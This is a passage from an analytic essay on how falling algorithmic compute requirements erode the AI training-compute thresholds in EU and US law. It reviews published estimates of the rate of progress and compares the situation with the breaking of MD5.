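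The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that its advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, which means it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. The advantage is 352× when extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Ho and colleagues had estimated it at only about 7×, using an equation in which the advantage hardly changed with scale.

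The second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and training text. A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. An influential 2020 study favoured large models, but the 2022 Chinchilla study showed that model size and text should grow in proportion. At 2023 budgets, this correction gives a 3.7× gain, assuming developers had followed the earlier advice.

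The improvements that work equally well at any scale contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the three factors gives a total of about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' figure is still 6.5 times as large, though it starts in 2014, so the periods differ slightly.

If this is right, much of what looks like a steady flow of inventions is one invention whose benefit grows each year because companies keep buying more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that all use the same improved kind of Transformer. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an equation for an extreme version of this idea, in which better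 algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If compute is held constant, capability eventually stops rising.

The main weakness is the extrapolation. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so applying their results to 2023 training budgets means extrapolating by at least five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the curves fixed at a point inside the range of their experiments, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Over 11 years, that is 1.8× to 2.6× a year, so the annual rate is less sensitive to this change than the total. Another version of the test gave a range of 17× to 2.16 million×. The study also stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on training data.

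Small models gained much less. According to Gundlach and colleagues, total progress at 10^16 FLOP may have been only 20× over a decade when hardware improved by about 32×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* used an earlier version of their figures to estimate a 155× gain at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025. At that rate, the compute needed halved every 13 months, about half the speed at the leading edge.

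### Why falling prices are a poor guide

By most estimates, the price of using AI at a given level of capability has fallen faster than the training compute needed to reach that level, and people often quote the two together. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used prices from April 2024 to late 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model through a benchmark. For a fixed score, the price fell by about 5× to 10× a year. Earlier estimates of up to 1,000× used the price per token (a short piece of text) and didn't account for newer models often writing far more tokens to answer the same question.

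Part of the fall in price comes from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, the price study looked separately at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because any company can host them. It then divided by the fall in hardware prices, leaving about 3× a year from better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.22×, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×, and notes that this is close to the rate for pre-training.

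The agreement is not strong evidence for either figure, because a model can become cheaper to run without needing less compute to train. Developers often train a small model for much longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost, because each later use then costs less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a developer can cut the compute for each use about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more compute in training.

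Training costs can also overstate how far compute has fallen. Training the largest version of GPT-2 cost OpenAI an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and in 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it for $672. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) attributes about 10× of this drop to cheaper hardware and 3× to using fewer operations, which leaves roughly 2× for keeping the chips busier. These figures are rough because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how the original model was trained. If they are about right, the cost fell by a factor of around 70, while the number of operations, which is what a compute threshold counts, fell by a factor of only three.

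### The estimate of 60× a year

Aaron Scher gives the highest widely cited rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Catch-up progress is how quickly other developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. Scher measured it using the model that matched the capability with the least training compute. According to Forethought, the draft treaty he had helped to write, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, was based on the assumption that the compute needed for a capability falls 3× a year.

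He used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025, and the models' scores on an index that combines ten benchmarks. He then drew a line for each of a dozen score levels. The median rate was 16× a year. The 60× figure is an average weighted toward the levels where he trusted the data more. He forecast a lower rate for the following year, 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. But the title uses 60×, and *The Closing Window* gives the range of estimates as 3× to 60×.

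Readers raised several objections when Scher posted the analysis online. One critic argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. Starting from such high compute would make the next efficient model look like a breakthrough. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the claim.

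A more serious objection was that the method gives very different rates for different score levels. In the main analysis, they ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× per year. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, some rates reached billions. He agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but pointed out that nearly all the rates were above the 3× he had previously believed.

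The critic also thought the method overstates progress. Developers of newer models are more likely to train them to do well on popular benchmarks, and over time the questions leak into the training data. Newer models also reason at length before answering, so using them takes more compute, which offsets some of the savings in training. Scher accepted the point about benchmarks but thought the extra compute for reasoning mattered little for catastrophic risk. He cited a study in which a successful cyberattack with AI cost about $24 in computation.

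Scher and the critic ended up with similar forecasts for the compute needed to reach a score that had taken about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in September 2025. Scher expected it to fall 20-fold within a year, and the critic expected about 13-fold but still believed that this way of measuring exaggerates progress. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress.

A larger study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), gives similar results. It analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separated the effect of compute from improvements that all developers shared and from the advantages of particular companies. Shared improvements were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute between the first part of the period and the last, or roughly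 3.5× a year. But the least compute that any major developer needed for a modest score fell by a factor of 50 over about two years, or roughly 7× a year. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000, or roughly 90× a year.

The same data can therefore give a rate near Ho's first estimate or one above Scher's. The lower rate describes how the average developer improved, while the higher one tracks whichever model needed the least compute at each date, including models that a company may have specialised for this kind of test. Some of these outliers surely reflect real skill. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, and after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th.

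Other evidence suggests much slower progress. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted a curve to earlier models and checked it against later ones. On four of six benchmarks the curve still described the later models well, which suggests that the compute needed for a given score had hardly fallen. In mathematics the later models kept scoring above the curve. A single rate for all capabilities hides such differences, and a dangerous capability could follow either pattern.

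### Data, distillation and post-training

In February 2026, Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a capability was falling about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. As of September, this was still the latest estimate of the rate on Epoch AI's list of its own work. Ho said the number might change from day to day. He doubted that new algorithms alone could explain so fast a rate. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year it should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. He thought scale-dependent gains explained part of the discrepancy and better data explained much of the rest.

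Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now carefully select and rewrite their text, and generate some of it to teach particular skills. Millidge also saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more, particularly because reinforcement learning had started to work.

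Patel and Han tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together cut it by a factor of about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year. Multiplying the two separate savings would give 44, so the gains overlap here as well.

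Gundlach found almost the same rate with a different method. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, always on the same data. From GPT-2 in 2019 to the 2026 records, the compute needed fell by about 1.6× a year. Adding a rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises this to about 2.2×. Gundlach warns that contestants have tuned their methods to this one task and that some of their tricks would not work on larger models.

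Both results are consistent with a much higher rate for recent leading models. They concern pre-training at around 10^18 or 10^19 FLOP, where scale-dependent gains are small. They also leave out two ways to gain capability with little compute that have become important since 2023.

The first is distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, its larger teacher, with about 3% of BERT's training compute. This saves compute only for developers who already have BERT, since anyone starting from nothing would have to train both models, using about 103% of BERT's training compute. Most estimates count only the smaller model, so they show distillation as a saving of more than 30×. Scher includes this saving deliberately, because developers who are catching up will usually have stronger models to learn from. A researcher estimating how efficiently the first model of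 its kind could be trained should leave it out.

The second is post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models performed on some science and mathematics benchmarks as if they had been pre-trained with about ten times more compute. In its summary of the evidence, Epoch AI notes that no estimate fully captures this progress, because companies publish so little about how much compute they use for post-training. Epoch AI has also concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model.

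### A tenfold fall from 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, which is the American threshold, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r every year. After t years, the capability takes 10^26 ÷ r^t FLOP. This amount reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP when r^t = 10, so t = 1 ÷ log10(r). If r is 3, t is 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years.

| Estimate | What it measures | Rate a year | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed after two years |
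|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small models, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 4.9 years | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | 3.1 years | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of released models, pre-training only | 3× | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho's guess of February 2026 | All training compute, including post-training | 10× | 1 year | 10^24 |
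| Scher's median | Cheapest model at each benchmark level | 16× | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Scher's weighted average | The same | 60× | Under 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Performing 10^26 FLOP in a week would take about 530,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running at full speed. Two years later, the same capability would need about 207,000 chips if the compute required fell at the lowest rate, 59,000 at 3× a year, and 150 at the highest rate, 60× a year. The compute needed to break MD5 fell by a factor of 17 million in one step. A fall that large would take 15 years at 3× a year and about four at 60×.

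The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and applies at every scale, which is doubtful over long periods. The last row implies that by 2028 a university department could achieve a capability that was at the limit of what the largest companies could do in 2026. Scher's data are weak evidence for such a forecast because they cover only about two years and mostly much smaller models.

### The rate that matters for a threshold

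A dangerous model may stay below the threshold because of a new algorithm, better data or a stronger model used as a teacher, and the cause makes no difference to a regulator. The relevant rate is therefore catch-up progress, which is measured by what models can do and includes everything that reduces the compute the law counts. A rate of 1.6× a year is too low for this purpose because it leaves out most of those reductions and comes from models millions of times smaller than the ones the laws cover. Price-based estimates are also unsuitable because they describe the cost of using a model.

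Ho's guess of 10× a year most closely matches what the laws count, because it is meant to include post-training. Scher's figures mostly cover pre-training, while the EU and the American states also count later stages such as reinforcement learning. He estimates that these stages added less than 10% to the compute for most models in his data, but some newer models use far more, so the legal count would fall more slowly than his. Benchmarks probably also exaggerate the rate. It is reasonable to plan for a tenfold fall every one to two years, though the evidence does not rule out a much faster or slower one.

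Catch-up progress can begin only after someone has reached the capability, and that first developer will probably be above the threshold. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models, and that the compute used for the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold in their data. Suppose a company first reaches a dangerous capability with 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, others could match it with 10^26 FLOP a year later and 10^25 a year after that. The law would cover the first company and give regulators some notice, but it would miss more and more of the companies that followed.

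Scale-dependence does little to prevent this. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply that a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 still keeps about half of the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Scale-dependence would matter more under a treaty that banned large training runs everywhere. Forethought argues that such a ban would hold better than the usual estimate of 3× a year suggests, because nobody could obtain the gains that appear only at larger scales. Developers would also have no new, larger models to distil. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that researchers with limited compute might offset this by putting more effort into methods that work well in small training runs. Current laws let companies train models as large as they like, so the largest models will keep improving and other developers will keep learning from them.

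## Where the comparison with MD5 holds and where it fails

No published work appears to compare the MD5 estimate with compute thresholds. The nearest is the essay *How powerful AI gets cheap*, which likens AI to cryptography as a whole. It argues that governments could monopolise cryptography only while it required expensive machines. In 1943 the US Navy paid $50,000 (about $1 million today) for each Bombe, a machine for breaking German codes. Personal computers later made cryptography cheap, and the monopoly collapsed. That account is mostly about cheaper hardware, whereas MD5 was broken by a better method.

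The narrower comparison, between one attack estimate and one number in a law, holds in some respects. Both numbers depend on what people currently know how to do, and in both cases someone may know more than has been published. But a threshold fails differently from a hash function, and AI research has no precedent for a drop in required computation as large and sudden as the one for MD5 in 2004.

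### Dependence on the best known method

The 1994 estimate gave the cost of the best known search. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP reflects a judgement about what models developers could build with that much compute and 2023 methods. Nobody has proved that breaking MD5 or building such models requires as much computation as these figures assume.

According to *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013), cryptographers usually handle this gap by conjecturing that the best known attack on a well-studied design is about as good as attacks will get. For MD5 the conjecture was wrong from the start, because the flaw was already in the design. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are similar. The companies say they lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed".

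Lawmakers who set a threshold assume less. They know training methods improve, and only have to assume that somebody will revise the number before it becomes useless.

AI also has a counterpart to Rogaway's point that a short program for printing a collision must exist, even if nobody knows it. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains the weights can have the same capability without training anything. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training compute measures the work needed to produce the first copy, so a threshold based on it does not limit later copies.

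### Early warnings and private discoveries

MD5's users had warnings in 1993 and 1996, and Stevens thinks the first should have counted against adopting it so widely. AI researchers get a similar warning when they try a new method on a small model before anyone uses it on a large one. But small trials can mislead in both directions. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with compute may look modest in a small experiment. A method could even make small models worse and large ones better. Conversely, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that work well at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

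A regulator who followed the research literature would therefore get false alarms and miss some real advances. Cryptographers have the same difficulty with partial attacks. But in 1996 Dobbertin could say what separated his partial attack from a full MD5 collision, whereas nobody can say how close researchers are to a much more efficient way of training models.

The two cases also both involve secrecy. Ars Technica's *Recent advances push Big Tech closer to the Q-Day danger zone* (2026) dates the Flame attack to around 2010, two years before it became public. The US and Israel reportedly built Flame together and used it against the Iranian government.

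AI companies have become more secretive about training. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, details leak, or another team makes the same discovery.

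Secrecy does less direct damage to a compute threshold than to a hash function. People who relied on MD5 had no protection against an attack they had never heard of. A developer with a secret training method still has to count the operations used in training, and the law applies to that count regardless of the method. But secrecy may still lead lawmakers to set the threshold too high without knowing it, because they have to judge the rate of progress from models whose compute outsiders can estimate.

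### One counterexample and many misses

A single faster method was enough to disprove Rivest's conjecture about MD5 collisions, but a compute threshold is only a filter, so no single model can disprove it in the same way.

Suppose that 20 models deserve scrutiny and 18 of them are above the threshold. The threshold misses two but is still useful to regulators. If better methods let half of the 20 stay below the threshold, it has become a poor filter, though no single model marks the point where that happened. Its accuracy would probably decline gradually, as Heim and Koessler expect.

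A threshold can also be too low and need raising, whereas the least work known to be enough for an MD5 collision can only fall. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but they also give reasons to raise one. For example, experience may show that models just above the threshold pose little risk, or society may get better at dealing with the harm they could do.

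The comparison fits a training ban better than it fits a disclosure law. *The Closing Window* considers a treaty that would ban training above a set amount of compute, and argues that such a treaty must prevent catastrophically dangerous models from being trained at all. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Its owner could promise to delete it, but other governments could not verify that every copy was gone. One dangerous model trained below the compute limit could therefore defeat the treaty's purpose, much as one careless certificate authority endangered every website in 2008.

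A disclosure law can miss a dangerous model and still be worth having, because it doesn't guarantee that such models will be prevented. The harm from the missed model could be just as great.

### How people would find out

Checking Wang's corrected collision took seconds. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that such quick checks make cryptanalysis unusually well suited to AI. A program can test directly whether a proposed key decrypts a message, whereas researchers in other fields must rely on ambiguous measures or slow laboratory experiments.

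Tests for dangerous capabilities have both of those problems. Evaluators cannot responsibly let people build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps them, so they rely on substitutes such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not discover all of a model's dangerous capabilities straight away, and that some may become apparent only after many people have access to it. A threshold could stop covering the models that matter without anyone noticing for some time, whereas MD5's failure was public knowledge within a day or two of Wang's talk.

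Some results in cryptanalysis are hard to check too, including Anthropic's attack on shortened AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that nobody can run that attack, so it is unclear how much of the calculated speedup is real. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) measures AI only on attacks efficient enough to run, because theoretical ones would need too much time, data or computation. MD5 was an easy case because the attack took little enough computation that people could run it and produce an example. A model's dangerous capabilities will rarely be so easy to demonstrate before they do harm.

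### Who gains from a better method

After 2004, better methods helped anyone who wanted to forge a document and nobody who relied on MD5. In AI the effect is less one-sided. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a simple model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, p. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either change makes an existing level of performance cheaper to reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Either change also lets every developer get more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

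They illustrate this with a large company, a smaller company and an individual, each of whom spends a constant amount. At first none of them can train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to train one, then the smaller company and eventually the individual, but by then the large company has moved on to capabilities that the other two can't afford. In practice the largest developers have also raised their spending faster than everyone else, which widens their lead.

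If this is right, a fixed threshold will still cover the developers who reach new capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing these developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". They see the time before a dangerous capability spreads as a chance to prepare. For example, a leading company could use its model to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

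MD5 has almost no equivalent of the performance effect. A forger who has two documents with the same hash gains nothing from more computing power, so cheaper attacks only increase the number of people who can forge documents. Pilz and colleagues call this kind of limit a performance ceiling. Their example is handwritten digit recognition, where accuracy passed 99% in the early 2000s and left the leaders little room to stay ahead.

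Some dangerous capabilities may resemble MD5 in this respect. If a model can already help somebody make a toxic agent, it may not matter that a richer company has a better model. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable system for predicting protein structures might not easily find a cure for an agent designed with a weaker one. They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but recognise that some could appear first in smaller models. Biology is the obvious exception. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3 and a millionth of the American threshold.

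The argument also depends on the pace of improvement. If the compute needed for a capability falls 10× a year, a developer with 100 times as much compute as its followers is two years ahead of them. If everyone suddenly obtained a method 100 times more efficient, the followers could match the leader's existing models at once. The leader could use the same method to train a better model, which the law would still cover. But governments would lose the two years they might have used to prepare for the old capability to spread.

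### How large a sudden drop could be

The MD5 attack of 2004 cut the work by a factor of 2^24, or about 17 million. If the compute needed for an AI capability falls by a factor of r each year, the same reduction takes t years, where r^t = 2^24. Taking logarithms gives

t = 24 × log 2 ÷ log r

which is about 15 years at 3× a year, 7 years at 10× and 4 years at 60×, the highest rate in MIRI's analysis. The table applies the same calculation to some smaller steps.

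| Step | Reduction in work | Equivalent at 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published MD5 collision attack, 2004 | 17 million times | 15 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| First attack on full SHA-1, 2005 | 2,000 times | 7 years | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Largest later improvement for MD5, 2007 | 128 times | 4.4 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| Transformer compared with LSTM, at 2017 training budgets | 77 times | 4 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |

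These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Dividing 10^26 FLOP by 17 million gives 6 × 10^18, which a single A100 chip at full speed could perform in about five hours. There is no evidence that anyone could train a model of that class with so little compute, now or in 15 years. The annual rates come from a much narrower range of models and dates than this calculation covers.

The last row is the largest single step Gundlach and colleagues found. Their 77× gain is partly extrapolated from small experiments, and the estimate in another study they cite is 20 to 50×. Even 77× is about 200,000 times smaller than the MD5 step.

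One likely reason is that the MD5 estimate assumed brute force, so the first attack to use MD5's internal structure could improve on it enormously. After that, no improvement exceeded a factor of 128, which is much closer to the Transformer's gain. AI developers have been refining their methods for many years, so they are probably not starting from anything as inefficient as brute force. This argument is plausible but unproven, because nobody knows the least compute that a given capability requires. *The Closing Window* describes a far more efficient kind of AI as a speculative possibility that could make training thresholds obsolete.

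A jump far smaller than MD5's could still matter. After a 77-fold improvement, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.3 × 10^24, well below both the American and European thresholds. At a rate of 10× a year, that is almost two years of progress at once, and legislatures often take longer to amend a law.

Gundlach and colleagues think such jumps are normal. They describe progress as long periods of small refinements, interrupted by rare changes of architecture. On a logarithmic scale, the move to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gains they measured at 2023 budgets. But they found only one change of that size in 11 years, too few to predict when another will come. Part of the Transformer's benefit also arrived gradually, as companies trained larger models.

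### What it takes to find a better method

Neither the MD5 attack nor the Transformer took much computing power to discover. Wang's team found the key step of their attack by hand and needed a large computer for only about an hour to produce the collisions.

Barnett looked for the equivalent figures in AI in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used, then added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics processors. That is 2.5 million times less than the American threshold, and one A100 at full speed could do it in a day and a half.

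Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. About half used no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Regulators who monitor only the largest training runs will therefore see little of the research that makes their threshold outdated.

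The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and the earlier work those experiments built on. The list covers pre-training in open models, so it omits whatever companies have kept secret. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute, but many of these perform the same mathematics more efficiently on the available hardware. They save time or memory but may not reduce the number of operations, the unit in which thresholds are set.

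The most serious limitation is that inventing a method takes less compute than showing that it works at scale. Barnett measured the compute needed for invention. Gundlach and colleagues argue that researchers may need large training runs to recognise which inventions matter, because the most important ones can look unimpressive in small tests. MD5 was different because an hour on one server was enough to prove the attack worked. A small group could invent a method as important as the Transformer, but it would probably take a company with a lot of compute to discover its importance.

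Research is also becoming more expensive. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute to develop, Barnett found that the amount grew about 2.5× a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continued, the typical new method in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP to develop. Researchers with less compute might adapt by running smaller experiments and abandoning weak ideas sooner, so the trend is better evidence of how much compute researchers have chosen to use than of how much they need.

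### AI-run research

All the innovations Barnett listed date from a time when people did the research. AI systems could make sudden jumps more likely by trying many more ideas. *The Closing Window* points out that models able to automate AI research could find better algorithms just by running, without new training. No current law would count that computation. Automated research would also be harder to restrict than human research, because fairly few people can now advance the field and a government could in principle track them.

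Whether AI-run research would speed itself up depends on what economists call returns. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho explains that returns are 1 if doubling the total research done so far doubles training efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. When returns are above 1, each gain in efficiency provides enough extra AI research to bring the next gain sooner, while below 1 the process slows down. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

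Ho sees errors in opposite directions in these estimates. Most assume that the compute needed for a capability has been falling 3× a year, and using Ho's own figure of 10× would raise the estimated returns severalfold. But the estimates credit researchers with gains that came from using a few scale-dependent methods with ever more compute, and AI researchers could not repeat those gains by thinking harder. Ho leans towards thinking that compute will hold the process back, but accepts that better training data might get around the limit.

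Even so, Ho gives a probability of about 15% that, if AI automated the research, efficiency would improve by five orders of magnitude in a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a capability would take about 17 months to fall as far as the compute needed for an MD5 collision did. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^21 after one year, a tenth of the level at which the strictest treaty proposal would start monitoring. The 15% is one person's informal guess, but it is too high for lawmakers to ignore because they have no procedure for revising a threshold that quickly.

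Cryptanalysis offers some evidence of what AI can already discover. Claude's attack on HAWK-256 reduced the work by a larger factor than Wang's attack on MD5. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models tested on *CryptanalysisBench* broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and 12 full-strength ones. The success on the easier schemes is hard to interpret because the models may have memorized the known attacks, nearly all of which are old and public.

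These results are weaker evidence about AI research, where feedback is slower. A model attacking a cipher learns within moments whether it has found the key. A new training method can be tested quickly on a small network, but only an expensive run shows whether the gain holds at scale. Automated research should therefore find small, general improvements more easily than an advance as large as the Transformer, and many small improvements would quickly make a threshold less effective even without a breakthrough.

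There are signs that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. Epoch AI also found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed a very demanding piece of code on about 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. Neither finding shows that AI is discovering better training methods. The first concerns what models can do, not how much compute they take, and writing code faster is only one part of research.

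If AI speeds up discovery, the largest developers will probably benefit first, because they have the strongest models and the most chips to run them on. They also have commercial reasons to use a more efficient method to train a better model instead of a cheaper one. The first sign of a jump in efficiency would then be an unexpectedly capable model above the threshold, where the law already requires its developer to assess it. The threshold would fail later, when the method leaked or somebody else found it, and regulators could not know in advance how long that would take.

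## Ways to keep a threshold current or replace it

Nobody can predict how quickly more efficient training will undermine a compute threshold, so it matters a lot how easy the number is to change. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that every threshold have an update mechanism. The EU has such a mechanism but has not used it. In US states, changing the number normally takes a new law.

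### Who can change the number

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission must amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold "when necessary" to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it adopts itself. Under Chapter XI, the Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the amendment, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the amendment within three months, or extend that period by three more. If both say before then that they won't object, the amendment takes effect sooner.

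An amendment takes effect within about six months of its adoption, unless Parliament or the Council blocks it. In six months, the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of 1.7 if it falls 3× a year, or 3.2 if it falls 10× a year. The procedure is fast enough to keep up with any change except a sudden jump.

Deciding to use it has taken much longer. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had recruited outside experts to advise on classifying models, and JRC (2025) lists a report on training compute thresholds among the six they produced. More than a year later, the threshold is still 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have proposed another. France and Germany are pushing for a higher number,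 so any proposal to lower it would meet objections.

The Commission can also designate a single model as a systemic risk without changing the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk. It does not appear to have announced any designations so far.

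In the United States, the Commerce Secretary could have replaced the thresholds in Biden's executive order at any time during the 15 months it was in force, but never did. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can make the change. New York and Illinois have also written 10^26 into their statutory definitions. State legislatures can act quickly; New York, for example, amended its law about three months after the governor signed it. But that amendment brought the law into line with California's, and if one state changed its threshold without the others, the laws would no longer match.

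### How many models a fixed number covers

Better methods let capable models stay below a fixed compute threshold, while bigger budgets and cheaper chips push more and more unremarkable models above it. The rest of this history has mostly concerned the missed models, but regulators will probably notice the unremarkable ones first, because developers file paperwork for them.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the size of the surplus. They started with the world's total compute for AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1× a year. That rate is a weighted average of a published forecast of 3.4× and the 6.3× growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023, with three times as much weight on the forecast. They assumed 40% of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

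They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used 90% of the compute, and models in the next tenfold range used 8.6%. The size of the largest model was uncertain, so they let it take from about 5% to 50% of the year's training compute. A program filled each size range with random models until the compute ran out, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times.

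The table gives the median forecast, with the 90% interval in brackets. The fixed-threshold columns count all models released by the end of the year, while the last column counts only that year's new models.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
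| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and all the real counts fell inside their 90% intervals. However, they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens the test. Later evidence is thin but roughly agrees with the forecast. In April 2025 Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, six of which had appeared in the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, which is above the median forecast but inside the interval. A year later Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months, and the median forecast for 2026 was 32 new models. A proper check would need a reliable count for 2026, which is hard to produce while companies keep their training compute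 secret.

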